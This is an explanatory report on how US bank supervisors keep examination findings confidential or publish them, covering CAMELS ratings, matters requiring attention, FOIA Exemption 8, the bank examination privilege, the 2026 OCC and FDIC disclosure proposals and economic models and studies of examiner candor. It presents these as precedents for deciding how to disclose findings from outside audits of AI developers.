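# Confidential bank examinations and published stress tests as precedents for disclosing AI audit findings

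## How bank supervisors examine banks and what they publish

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of banks by government agencies whose staff can read a bank's internal records. Examiners check that a bank obeys written rules, but they also judge whether it lends prudently, whether its managers understand the risks they take, and whether it could survive a bad year. Where they find weaknesses, they press for changes. In the United States, the agencies keep most of these judgments secret but publish some, including formal orders against particular banks and the results of stress tests, which project a large bank's losses in a hypothetical recession.

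Bank supervisors and people who design outside audits of leading AI developers both have to decide which findings the public should see, in what detail and when. AI auditors, like bank examiners, work from non-public information, and publishing a finding could warn the public or show attackers a weakness. Audit designers look to banking because its supervisors have published some findings and withheld others for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects.

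### Opaque banks, runs and deposit insurance

A bank borrows money that depositors can withdraw at any time and lends it out for years. A small bank might have $1 billion of assets: $200 million of US Treasury bonds, $400 million of home mortgages and $400 million of business loans. If it owes depositors $940 million, the remaining $60 million is its capital, the shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

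Outsiders cannot easily tell what the bank's business loans are worth, because each is a private contract with a borrower whose accounts they have never seen. If the bank overvalues those loans by 15%, its capital is already gone without outsiders knowing. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, counts this opacity among the main reasons supervision exists separately from rule enforcement in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* He also points out that regulators want to limit the risk of failure but cannot measure it directly, so they have to regulate stand-ins such as capital and liquidity (a bank's stock of cash and assets it can sell quickly).

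The mismatch between deposits and loans also exposes the bank to runs. If a rumor leads depositors to withdraw their money, the bank can pay the first $200 million by selling its Treasury bonds. After that it must quickly sell mortgages and business loans to buyers who cannot judge their quality and will bid low. Selling all $800 million of these loans at a 10% discount would cost the bank $80 million, more than its capital, so a run can ruin a bank that was solvent when the run began. Because the bank pays depositors in the order they arrive, even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound has reason to withdraw if others seem likely to.

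Deposit insurance removes that reason up to a limit, which in 2023 was generally $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. Companies and wealthy customers often hold far more, and they can still run. In March 2023, several banks with $100 billion or more of assets, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed after large withdrawals of uninsured deposits, according to the preamble to *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a joint rule of two federal bank agencies, the OCC and FDIC. Those depositors were reacting to real weaknesses in the banks' finances.

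Deposit insurance also lets a bank take more risk without paying insured depositors a higher interest rate, because they no longer need to care how it invests. The insurer bears part of the loss if the investments fail. Supervisors monitor the bank in the insured depositors' place. The people who would act on a published finding are mostly uninsured depositors, bondholders and shareholders, who still have money at risk. They might push the bank to fix its problems, or they might pull their money out, and much of the argument over disclosure depends on which is more likely.

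### The capital ratio

Supervisors and investors usually express a bank's ability to absorb losses as a capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk weighting counts safer assets at a smaller share of their value. With weights of zero for Treasury bonds, 50% for mortgages and 100% for business loans, the example bank has risk-weighted assets of $0 + $200 million + $400 million = $600 million. Its capital ratio is $60 million ÷ $600 million, or 10%.

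If a tenth of the business loans then turn out to be worthless, the bank writes off $40 million. This leaves $20 million of capital and $560 million of risk-weighted assets, so the ratio drops to 3.6%, below the 4.5% minimum that the international Basel rules set for common shareholders' capital. A loss equal to 4% of the bank's total assets has wiped out two thirds of its capital. A stress test does this kind of calculation for each large bank, using the losses it would suffer in an imagined recession.

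### Three agencies and one examination

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which dates from the 1860s, charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises insured state-chartered banks outside that system. The banks vary widely in size. According to *Supervisory Developments*, a Federal Reserve publication, the Federal Reserve oversaw 3,316 community banking organizations with combined assets of $3.1 trillion at the end of 2025, and eight very large global banks with combined assets of $16.7 trillion.

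A bank normally undergoes a full examination every 12 months, but smaller banks in good condition can qualify for an 18-month interval. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced in September that more of these smaller banks would be eligible. Gayed's *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not* (2026) puts the new ceiling at $6 billion of assets, twice the old one, though eligibility still depends on capital, management, ratings and enforcement history. Sanneh's *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026) reported that the agencies expect the change to help at most 188 banks. Examination of large banks is closer to continuous. The Federal Reserve OIG (2026), the central bank's inspector general, describes a dedicated team for each large bank, which reviews that bank alone or compares one practice across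 several banks.

Before its examiners arrive at the example bank, the OCC asks for records using the standard request letter in *Community Bank Supervision*, its manual for examiners. Some of these records are so sensitive that the agencies now worry about holding them. In July 2026 the agencies said they would restrict how examiners send and store the most sensitive data, with on-site review as one alternative, and would tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromised it, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*.

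An examiner-in-charge then leads the visit. The OCC's *Examination Planning and Control* makes this person responsible for coordinating the other examiners, keeping the bank's managers informed and making sure the working papers document the findings well enough for someone else to trace them. The team reads loan files, marks down loans that borrowers seem unlikely to repay in full, questions managers and tests the bank's controls. It must examine the bank thoroughly enough to rate it, which is how an early edition of the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* defined a full examination.

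The visit ends with a report of examination. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018) requires the report to include the examiners' conclusions, a narrative on the ratings, an assessment of the bank's risks and a page for the directors' signatures. If examiners find violations of law or matters requiring attention, they add sections on them.

The rating is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank a composite score on the same scale, which they set by judgment rather than by simply averaging the six. The agencies rate more than 8,500 institutions this way, including credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026),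 the council through which the agencies agree on common examination standards, finished the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The revision keeps the six components and ties the scores more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances. Each agency still has to adopt it, and OCC examiners will use the old version until the OCC does, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

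A matter requiring attention, or MRA, is a written finding of a problem that the bank must correct. Suppose examiners discover that the example bank has made most of its business loans to owners of office buildings in one city and has never worked out how falling rents would affect those loans. They would describe the deficiency to the bank's managers and board and explain what would count as fixing it. Supervisors close the finding only after checking that the bank has fixed the problem. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent category, the matter requiring *immediate* attention.

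The OCC and FDIC have applied a stricter test for matters requiring attention (MRAs) since November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out the test. Examiners may issue an MRA for a violation of banking law. Otherwise, the practice must be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation", and it must either have already materially harmed the bank's finances or be one that examiners could reasonably expect to harm them or to cost the insurance fund a material sum. A weakness that doesn't meet this test becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore. Consumer Finance Monitor explains that examiners will have to connect a finding to a material financial risk, and that a gap in the bank's policies will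 no longer be enough by itself. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Some commenters on the rule objected that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that their own experience did not support this. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides summarizing recent research for a conference of Columbia University and the Bank Policy Institute, supports the critics' view that weak governance and management often show up before financial stress does. The dispute matters for disclosure because it determines which warnings examiners record in the confidential file, and only recorded warnings can be published later.

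If a bank does not correct a serious problem, the agency can lower its rating or take enforcement action. In an informal action, the bank makes a confidential commitment, such as a memorandum of understanding, that the agency cannot enforce directly in court. Formal actions have legal force and include cease-and-desist orders, fines and, at the extreme, ending the bank's deposit insurance.

### What is secret and what is public

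US law treats the information a bank examination produces, usually called confidential supervisory information, as the agency's property, even when the document is in the bank's own files. Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* includes in this category examination reports, ratings, non-public enforcement actions and even the bank's internal papers discussing them.

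| Item | What it contains | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Examination reports and CAMELS ratings | The examiners' full assessment and scores | The bank and its supervisors |
| MRAs | Weaknesses the bank must correct | The bank and its supervisors |
| Informal enforcement actions | Undertakings to fix problems | The bank and its supervisors |
| Formal enforcement actions | Binding orders, agreements and fines | Normally the public, since 1989 |
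| Stress test results | Projected losses and capital ratios, bank by bank | The public, since 2009 |
| Resolution plan, public section | An outline of the bank's business and of how it could fail in an orderly way | The public |
| Resolution plan, confidential section | The detailed strategy and the data behind it | The bank and its supervisors |
| Aggregate supervision reports | Totals and trends, with no bank named | The public |

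Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) reports that in June and August 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed letting banks share confidential information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. The proposals would let more private parties see this information but would not disclose any more of it to the public. The OCC has also begun to publish more about its methods. Alongside the final rule in August, it released its internal manual on matters requiring attention (MRAs) for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). Anyone can now read the standard for a finding, though the findings remain secret. Regulators also publish some of their assessments of banks' resolution plans. The Federal Reserve's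 *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) covers the plans filed in October 2025.

Aggregate reports are a middle course between keeping findings confidential and publishing them for each bank, but they have limits. The Federal Reserve disclosed 121 open findings at the eight largest US banking groups at the end of 2025. That is an average of about 15 each, but readers cannot tell whether the findings are spread evenly or one bank has half of them. The totals also shift when supervisors change their definitions. Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reported that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets now counted as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. The Federal Reserve had changed its definition of "well managed" in January 2026, and in its own report it attributed the increase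 that followed to the new definition.

Counts of public orders also need careful interpretation. Campbell (2026) reports in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity* that federal regulators' public citations of banks have fallen steadily for a decade under presidents of both parties. The public count can't show whether banks behaved better or supervisors settled more problems in private. This is one reason secrecy shields supervisors as well as banks. Tarullo argues that the agencies are less accountable to Congress and the public because supervisory work is hard to monitor.

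### How researchers measure the market's reaction

When an agency does publish something about a bank, researchers often judge its effect with an event study. The idea is to separate the part of a share price movement that belongs to the news from the part that the whole market shared. The researcher first takes the bank's daily returns over some months before the announcement and fits a straight line relating them to the market's returns. The slope, beta, measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. The intercept, alpha, is its average daily return when the market stands still. Then, for the day of the announcement:

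abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Suppose a bank has an alpha of 0.02% and a beta of 1.3, and an agency publishes an order against it on a day when the market falls 2%. The line predicts a return of 0.02% + 1.3 × (−2%) = −2.58%. If the shares fall 7%, the abnormal return is −7% − (−2.58%) = −4.42%. To see whether that could be chance, the researcher compares it with the usual scatter of the share's daily returns around the line. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the abnormal return is nearly three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to absorb it.

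The method measures only how investors react to surprises, so publishing a finding they had already guessed does not move share prices, even when the finding is grave. Good news for some banks and bad news for others can also cancel out in an average, so some studies measure the size of price movements regardless of direction. Stress tests are harder to study because the agency publishes results for many banks on the same day. Bank shares tend to move together, so twenty reactions on one day are much weaker evidence than twenty on separate dates.

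A share price also reflects only what shareholders think their stake is worth, and it can rise because the public has learned that the government will rescue the bank. An event study cannot show what confidentiality achieved, because a secret finding has no announcement date. Researchers need other evidence for that, such as examination records that become available years later.

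## The law that keeps examination findings confidential

An examination finding could reach the public through the agency that wrote it, the bank that received it or a court that ordered its release. The Freedom of Information Act lets the agency refuse public requests for the finding. The agency's regulations forbid the bank to disclose it, and a court-made privilege helps the agency resist demands for it in lawsuits. The agency still has wide discretion to publish the finding itself.

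### Exemption 8 and the agencies' rules

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 gives anyone the right to request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 8 covers any matter "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that a bank supervisor prepares or uses. The Federal Reserve repeats this wording in its disclosure rule, *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020).

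Courts have read "related to" broadly. The OCC's (2026) proposal to rewrite its disclosure rules cites a 2014 decision that applied the exemption to any document logically connected to such a report. Courts have also found that the exemption is meant to prevent runs by depositors who learn of a bad report and to assure banks that they can cooperate with examiners in confidence.

Exemption 8 allows but does not require an agency to withhold a record. Under its own rule, the Federal Reserve withholds a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release.

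FOIA also binds only agencies, so it doesn't stop a bank from posting its own examination report online. The agencies' regulations forbid this (12 CFR part 261 for the Federal Reserve, part 4 for the OCC and part 309 for the FDIC). The Federal Reserve's definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI) includes any part of a document that would reveal the examiners' findings, so if a bank's directors discuss a matter requiring attention (MRA), that part of their minutes is confidential too. The definition excludes documents that a bank prepared for its own business and that don't reveal the examiners' views. It also excludes final orders that the law requires the agency to publish.

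Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 261.20*, confidential supervisory information remains the Federal Reserve's property, and nobody who holds it may disclose it without written permission from the agency's General Counsel, except where the rule provides otherwise. The exceptions differ between agencies. The OCC lets banks show findings to their lawyers, auditors and, in some cases, consultants. The FDIC currently requires prior approval for almost any disclosure other than giving certain examination materials to a parent company, according to its proposal for new rules, *Disclosure of Information* (2026).

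### Penalties and the Goldman Sachs case

The agencies can punish unauthorized disclosure with civil orders and fines. In August 2016, the Federal Reserve fined the investment bank Goldman Sachs $36.3 million because its staff had used confidential supervisory information in presentations to clients and prospective clients to win business. In a related episode in 2014, a Goldman banker who had once worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft of government property.

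In its current rule, the OCC warns of prosecution under the same statute, section 641 of the federal criminal code. The agency now doubts how broadly that statute applies. It cites a recent appeal in which the Justice Department argued that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value to the agency holding it. An examination report is worth something to a rival bank or a share trader, but the OCC uses it only to regulate. Prosecutors might therefore find it harder today to bring a case like the one over the 2014 leak.

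Penalties do little to stop hackers. In July 2026, the agencies offered on-site reading as a safeguard but insisted that examiners still have access to the data throughout an examination (FDIC, 2026). FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained, so material that examiners read at the bank and never copy may never become available for release, even decades later.

### The bank examination privilege

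Lawyers suing a bank often want to see what its examiners knew. The leading decision on whether they may is *In re Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency* (1992), written by Judge Ginsburg for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Shareholders had sued Fleet/Norstar, a New England banking group, alleging that it misled them about its bad loans between September 1989 and April 1990. They said its officers kept describing the group as insulated from the region's property slump. Fleet then reported more than twice as many nonperforming loans and leases for the first quarter of 1990 as for the quarter before.

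The shareholders asked Fleet for its examination reports, which they called a "unique and objective contemporaneous chronicle" of its condition. Fleet refused because federal rules barred it from releasing them. The OCC and the Federal Reserve refused too, so the shareholders subpoenaed the agencies. A trial judge ordered the agencies to produce everything they had already given Fleet, reasoning that sharing it had weakened their claim to secrecy. The judge also ordered them to produce the factual parts of their notes on interviews with Fleet's staff.

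The appeals court upheld the order for the factual parts of the notes. It rejected the trial judge's reasoning about the reports, because an agency does not give up the privilege by showing a bank the report on that bank, and examiners could hardly do their job without showing it. The court reasoned that supervision is "relatively informal and more or less continuous", and that communication between bank and examiner must be the same, in a passage quoted by the law firm K&L Gates. It sent the dispute over the reports back to the trial judge, who had not clearly weighed the reasons for and against disclosure.

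The privilege protects an agency's opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. Suppose a loan officer tells an examiner that nobody at the bank has calculated the effect of falling office rents. The examiner's record of that statement is factual, so a court can order its release. If the examiner then concludes that the bank's management is weak, that is an opinion, and the privilege protects it. A single sentence can contain both, as in "This borrower has missed four payments, so we classify the loan as doubtful." Courts therefore have to separate fact from opinion document by document.

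Agencies do not always claim the privilege for everything in their files. In *Lundy v. Interfirst Corp* (1985), a case in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., the OCC claimed no privilege over documents that a bank had submitted for its regular examination, but it resisted producing its own communications to the bank and its internal papers.

Even opinions are not completely safe. In a later case the D.C. Circuit told a trial judge to decide first whether the documents were privileged at all, without relying only on the Federal Reserve's confidentiality rules. If they were, the judge had to balance five factors taken from a 1979 case over the failure of Franklin National Bank:

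- how relevant the documents are
- whether the same evidence is available elsewhere
- how serious the lawsuit is
- what part the government plays in it
- whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future

The government's role in a lawsuit matters because the privilege could otherwise hide official misconduct. The D.C. Circuit held that the related privilege for internal government deliberations does not apply when a case depends on the government's intent.

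The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it even when its examination reports would help its defense. In 1997 a judge asked a bank for 12 years of reports to inspect in private. The OCC told the bank's lawyers not to comply and wrote to the judge to explain why. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* points out that secrecy is hard to preserve when a bank is fighting a private opponent in court.

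Even when a court overrides the privilege, it usually keeps the documents from the public. The model protective order in the OCC's proposal would require the parties to file them in sealed envelopes, show a jury only the relevant parts and certify at the end of the case that they have destroyed the documents.

### What a listed bank may tell its investors

Fleet's shareholders were complaining about what the bank had told them, an area where the secrecy rules conflict with securities law. A publicly traded company must not mislead investors about anything material, which roughly means anything a reasonable investor would consider important. A poor CAMELS rating or a serious MRA could easily be material, yet the bank may not reveal it. The OCC admits there is an "inherent tension" between its rules and securities law, and has asked for suggestions on how to resolve it.

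US law does not require companies to announce everything material, which narrows the conflict. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence violates the misleading-statements part of the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Companies must still report certain matters to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their finances.

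Suppose the example bank from the previous section has listed shares. Examiners have issued an MRA about its loans to office owners in one city and cut its management score from 2 to 4. The bank may tell investors how large those loans are, that they are concentrated in one city and that rents there are falling, because all of that comes from its own business records. It may also set aside more money for losses and cite rents and vacancies as the reason. It must not mention the MRA or the new score. But if it tells investors that it manages credit risk well, it could mislead them, because its managers know of serious weaknesses that it has left out. Its safest course is to disclose the facts behind the finding and avoid claims that the finding contradicts.

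This works less well when the examiners' decision itself matters to investors. A low rating can prevent a bank from buying another bank, and investors who know only about the office loans would not guess that. A bank negotiating a formal order has a similar problem, because the OCC treats the order as non-public until both sides have signed it. The bank may not release the order before then, even if its terms will be damaging.

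The difficulty is greatest when a weak bank sells new shares, perhaps because its supervisors want it to raise capital. Securities law is stricter about such sales. Investors can sue if the registration document omits a material fact that it should have contained, even if nothing else in the document is misleading. Yet the bank can't tell investors what its examiners concluded unless the agency grants its request to do so. The OCC has asked whether it should let banks include some non-public information in their regular reports to investors and, if so, which kinds.

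### The 2026 proposals

On June 30, 2026, the FDIC published its proposal to let banks share some findings without asking first, and the OCC published its own on August 5. The OCC received only 102 requests involving confidential supervisory information in 2025, but it believes the current rules discourage banks from asking. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) describes particular friction between banks and the financial technology companies they work with, which may have to help fix problems the banks are not free to tell them about.

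The OCC's six exceptions are the first six rows of the table. The FDIC's list overlaps with them but is not the same.

| Recipient | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement |
| Service providers | US-incorporated firms with a contract and a business need | Contracted firms that supply advice, technology or products used in serving customers |
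| Future senior executives | One candidate at a time for each post, with the board's approval | People who already have a job offer |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three for each deal, during good-faith negotiations | Up to three insured banks in five years, with no cap once a merger agreement exists |
| A merger partner's advisers | US-based lawyers and consultants | Lawyers and auditors |
| Non-profits, including trade associations | Allowed for combining anonymized data or for a trade association's advocacy | Not proposed, but the FDIC asks for comment |
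| Majority shareholders | Not proposed, but the OCC asks for comment | Allowed |

The OCC would allow this sharing when it is necessary or appropriate for effective supervision, and the FDIC would allow it when necessary or appropriate for business purposes. Simpson Thacher reads the OCC's limit on merger partners as two, but the limit is three in the OCC's own explanation.

Most recipients other than affiliates would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Under both proposals, the agreement would limit how they may use the information, bar them from passing it on and let the agency sue them if they break the agreement. The OCC would also require them to return or destroy the information afterwards. A possible merger partner would have to promise not to mention the findings in any agreement with the bank. The OCC fears that companies would otherwise make a merger conditional on a better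 rating, which would pressure examiners to grant one.

The exception for trade associations would allow some information to reach the public. Under a written agreement, a bank could share its findings with an association for a data collection lasting up to three months. The association would remove names, combine the findings with those of other banks, and publish the totals or use them to lobby for its members. The FDIC asks how it could stop readers from working out which bank a figure describes. Banks would also choose whether to contribute. Those with a grievance against their examiners might be the most willing, in which case the totals would make supervision look harsher than it is. An agency that published its own totals could avoid this bias by including every bank.

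Both agencies would end most secrecy after 25 years, but in different ways. The OCC would release records of that age to anyone who made a FOIA request, unless an exemption applied and the agency had good cause to refuse. A report from March 2023 would become eligible for release in March 2048. The FDIC would let banks disclose such records themselves, subject to privacy and trade secret law, unless it told them otherwise. A bank could still choose to keep its old FDIC findings private.

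The OCC would also delete the warning about criminal prosecution from its rule. The FDIC proposes nothing similar. The criminal statute would stay in force, and the OCC could still refer a case to the Justice Department, though it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The OCC's civil powers would not change. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) suggests that banks may need to be more careful, because the OCC could scrutinize a bank's controls if a merger partner traded on what it had learned.

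Apart from anonymized totals and old records, the proposed rule allows only private sharing. Banks could give the information only to the listed recipients, although the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (2026) reported that they could "publicly share" it. A possible buyer could learn that a bank's management score had fallen to 4, but the bank's uninsured depositors and ordinary shareholders still could not.

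Both rules were still proposals when public comment closed on October 5, 2026. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) gives that deadline for its rule. The Federal Reserve's current rule, from 2020, already lets banks share findings with affiliates. In mid-August 2026, Simpson Thacher thought the Federal Reserve might follow the other two agencies and loosen its rule further.

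### Objections to the proposals

Banks broadly support sharing more information. The community banks' trade group ICBA (2026) welcomed the FDIC's plan as something it had asked for. The OCC's terms are more contentious because they would require service providers to accept its regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors, and notes that the OCC identified no problem with the existing arrangements. The OCC says it needs to keep control of information once more people hold it, but has asked whether this condition is too burdensome.

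Allowing banks to share their examination findings could also expose them to pressure to do so. Under the current rules, a bank can tell a powerful technology supplier that the law forbids it to hand over its findings. The bank would lose that excuse if sharing were allowed, and the OCC asks whether suppliers might demand the findings as a condition of doing business. A confidentiality agreement would restrict what the supplier did with the findings but would not help the bank refuse to share them.

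Many banks hold confidential findings from both state and federal examiners. CSBS, the association of state bank regulators, warns that a bank could mistake a state agency's information for the FDIC's and disclose it without authority. The FDIC's proposal would not authorize that disclosure, but it relies on the bank to distinguish state information from the FDIC's.

Advocates of public disclosure can object that the proposals mainly help people who already do business with banks. The OCC says government accountability is one of its aims, yet the public would see no current finding about any named bank. The OCC replies that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away customers, start runs and make banks and examiners less frank. That is a serious argument for keeping a recent rating secret, if confidentiality does make people more candid. It is a much weaker argument for withholding anonymized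 totals, or a 15-year-old finding about a problem the bank fixed long ago.

The agencies give reasons for opening old records but little support for waiting 25 years. The OCC argues that by then most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will no longer apply, but this could often be true much sooner. The figure matches an existing FOIA limit, which stops agencies from using the privilege for internal deliberations to withhold records at least 25 years old. Both agencies have asked whether a different period would be better, and the OCC has also asked whether it should publish MRAs and ratings once they reach a certain age.

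## Whether confidentiality makes banks and examiners more candid

Supervisors defend secrecy mainly by arguing that it makes people frank. Andrew Hove, then vice chairman of the FDIC, told Congress in 1999 that banks need to know their supervisors will hold what they hear in "the strictest confidence" (quoted in Berlin 2015, *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*).

The argument for confidentiality is that it makes banks and examiners more candid. A bank's managers usually learn of a problem before the examiners do, and they are more willing to mention it if depositors, investors and rivals will not hear about it. Examiners write bluntly because they don't expect to defend their words in court or in a newspaper. The bank then gets an honest report early and fixes the problem while it is still small.

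Confidentiality can affect both what banks tell examiners and what examiners write in their reports. Publication could change one without the other. Managers might bring a lawyer to every interview, while examiners act sooner because they know outsiders will read their work. Or the bank might hand over its loan files as before, while examiners write more vaguely. Economists have mostly modeled the bank's candor, but many complaints about supervision in practice concern the examiners' candor.

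### Prescott's model of what banks tell supervisors

*Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott, 2008), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, contains the best-known model of how disclosure affects what banks tell their supervisors. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains the model in words. A supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank, so it depends partly on what the bank reports. A bank that admits to a problem faces the supervisor's demands, and if the supervisor publishes what it learns, the bank faces the market's reaction too. A healthy bank has nothing to fear from publication, but a troubled one may withhold information when the supervisor most needs it.

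A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows the trade-off. Let C be the total cost to the bank when its bad news comes out, p the chance that examiners find the problem unaided, and F the penalty for having hidden it. The bank confesses if

C ≤ p × (C + F)

Suppose a bank knows of bad loans that its examiners have a 25% chance of finding. The supervisor's demands would cost it $2 million, and the penalty for hiding the loans is $10 million. A bank caught hiding them pays both, so hiding costs 25% × $12 million = $3 million on average, and the bank is better off confessing. If the supervisor publishes its findings, and investors' reaction costs the bank another $4 million, confessing costs $6 million but hiding costs only 25% × $16 million = $4 million on average, so the bank keeps quiet. To make confessing the better choice again, the supervisor would have to raise its chance of finding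 the loans above 37.5%, which means more examiners, or raise the penalty above $18 million.

Letting banks choose whether to publish their reports doesn't avoid the problem. A bank with the top CAMELS rating of 1 would publish it. Investors would then assume that any silent bank had a 2 or worse, so banks with a 2 would publish to avoid being mistaken for those with a 3. This would continue until only the weakest banks stayed silent. Prescott and Slivinski conclude that a supervisor who wants to keep ratings secret must also forbid banks to reveal them, as US agencies do. The 2026 proposals on private sharing could set off the same process, because suppliers and merger partners would take a refusal to share as a bad sign.

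Prescott and Slivinski limited their argument to routine examinations. They supported publishing the 2009 stress test results because the tests were meant to reassure investors.

### The assumptions behind the model

Hamid Mehran, a financial economist, and Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon, object in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that Prescott's result depends on leaving out the benefits of publication, such as investors pressing a weak bank to reform. They argue that if those benefits exist, the supervisor should publish and punish dishonest bankers more heavily. Berlin is less confident about penalties, because a regulator that cares about the wider economy may be reluctant to cripple a bank over one misleading report.

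Prescott also assumes that the supervisor's response stays secret. In reality, investors can see when a bank suddenly raises capital or cuts its dividend. Berlin built a model in which they can. A weak bank ought to raise expensive capital, and it can either admit that it is weak or pretend to be strong. If it pretends, the regulator discovers the truth with probability *m* and makes it raise the capital. Otherwise the regulator treats it as a strong bank. The weak bank will therefore tell the truth only if

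chance of escaping the capital demand after confessing ≥ (1 − *m*) × chance that a strong bank escapes it

If the regulator detects 60% of lies and never asks strong banks for more capital, it has to excuse at least 40% of the weak banks that confess. Investors expect this leniency and price it into the banks' uninsured debt, which makes it even harder to get weak banks to be honest. In Berlin's model, a regulator that keeps its findings secret therefore gets candor by leaving some weak banks short of capital. The worse the regulator is at detecting lies, the more leniency it must offer, and Berlin finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's information is poor.

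### What the secret ratings contain

If examiners knew no more than investors, there would be little to keep secret. A few researchers with access to confidential ratings have tested whether examiners know more.

In *The information content of bank examinations*, Berger and Davies (1998) ran an event study of share prices around examinations, using data from 1985 to 1989 on institutions whose shares traded actively on major exchanges. They compared examinations that left the rating unchanged, improved it or worsened it, to separate three possible effects: reassurance that the bank's books were honest, the expectation that regulators would discipline the bank, and new information about its condition. Only downgrades had a consistently strong effect, apparently because they reflected bad news that investors had not yet heard. In the working paper behind the article, Berger and Davies estimated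 that the reassurance effect was close to zero and the discipline effect was relatively small. The ratings stayed secret, but some of the bad news seems to have reached investors through the loan figures in banks' quarterly accounts.

DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998) isolated examiners' private knowledge more directly in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, the working paper behind a 2001 journal article. They used public accounts to predict the ratings from 3,992 examinations of 1,079 national banks between 1986 and 1995, and their predictions matched the actual ratings 79% of the time. They treated the gap between a bank's actual and expected rating as a measure of what only the examiners knew. If a bank's accounts implied a 70% chance of a 2 and a 30% chance of a 3, its expected rating would be 2.3. An actual rating of 3 would leave a gap of 0.7, which counts as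 bad private news.

They averaged these gaps across the banks in each of 61 holding companies and compared the averages with the extra interest that investors demanded on the companies' subordinated debt between 1989 and 1995. Holders of this debt are repaid after other creditors if the company fails, so they worry about failure much as examiners do. Bad private news of one standard deviation was associated with a rise of about 0.28 percentage points in the extra interest, or 13% of the average. When the bad news was no more than about four months old, it also predicted further rises up to nine months ahead. Good private news predicted nothing, probably because managers had already announced it.

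Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, found that supervisors' forecasts were generally less accurate than those based on stock or bond prices, although supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other. Their 1998 working paper covered 184 bank holding companies from 1989 to 1992. According to DeYoung and colleagues, it found that past supervisory ratings explained 4.1% of the variation in bond ratings that the bond ratings' own history could not explain. The figure was only 1.6% for stock returns and changes in shareholdings. The working paper also suggested that supervisors may do better than the market shortly after an inspection.

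These studies are good evidence that examiners learn some bad news early. They are weaker evidence that confidentiality encourages candor, because they can't distinguish what a banker volunteered from what an examiner found in a loan file. They also show that, because examination results were secret, people who bought a holding company's debt in the months after a bad examination accepted too little interest for the risk.

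### How quickly examination information goes stale

In a Dallas Fed publication, Cole and Gunther compared CAMEL ratings (the predecessor of CAMELS) with a statistical model that used only public accounting data. By the third quarter after an examination, the public data tended to predict a bank's survival better than the rating did. A bank examined every 18 months would therefore spend much of that time with a rating that predicted failure less well than its published accounts.

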